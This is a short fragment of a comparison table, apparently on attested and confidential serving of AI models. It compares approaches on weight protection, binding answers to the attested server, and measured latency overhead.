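| The weights are still in use | Needs a confidential GPU | Yes, in protected CPU memory | Yes, for each attested answer | No |
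| This server answered | Needs a connection key in the quote | Yes, through the TLS key | Yes, through the answer's digest | No |
| Measured extra time | None reported for weights | 0.23 to 0.27 s per request | About 29 s per session with an 8-billion-parameter model | None reported |
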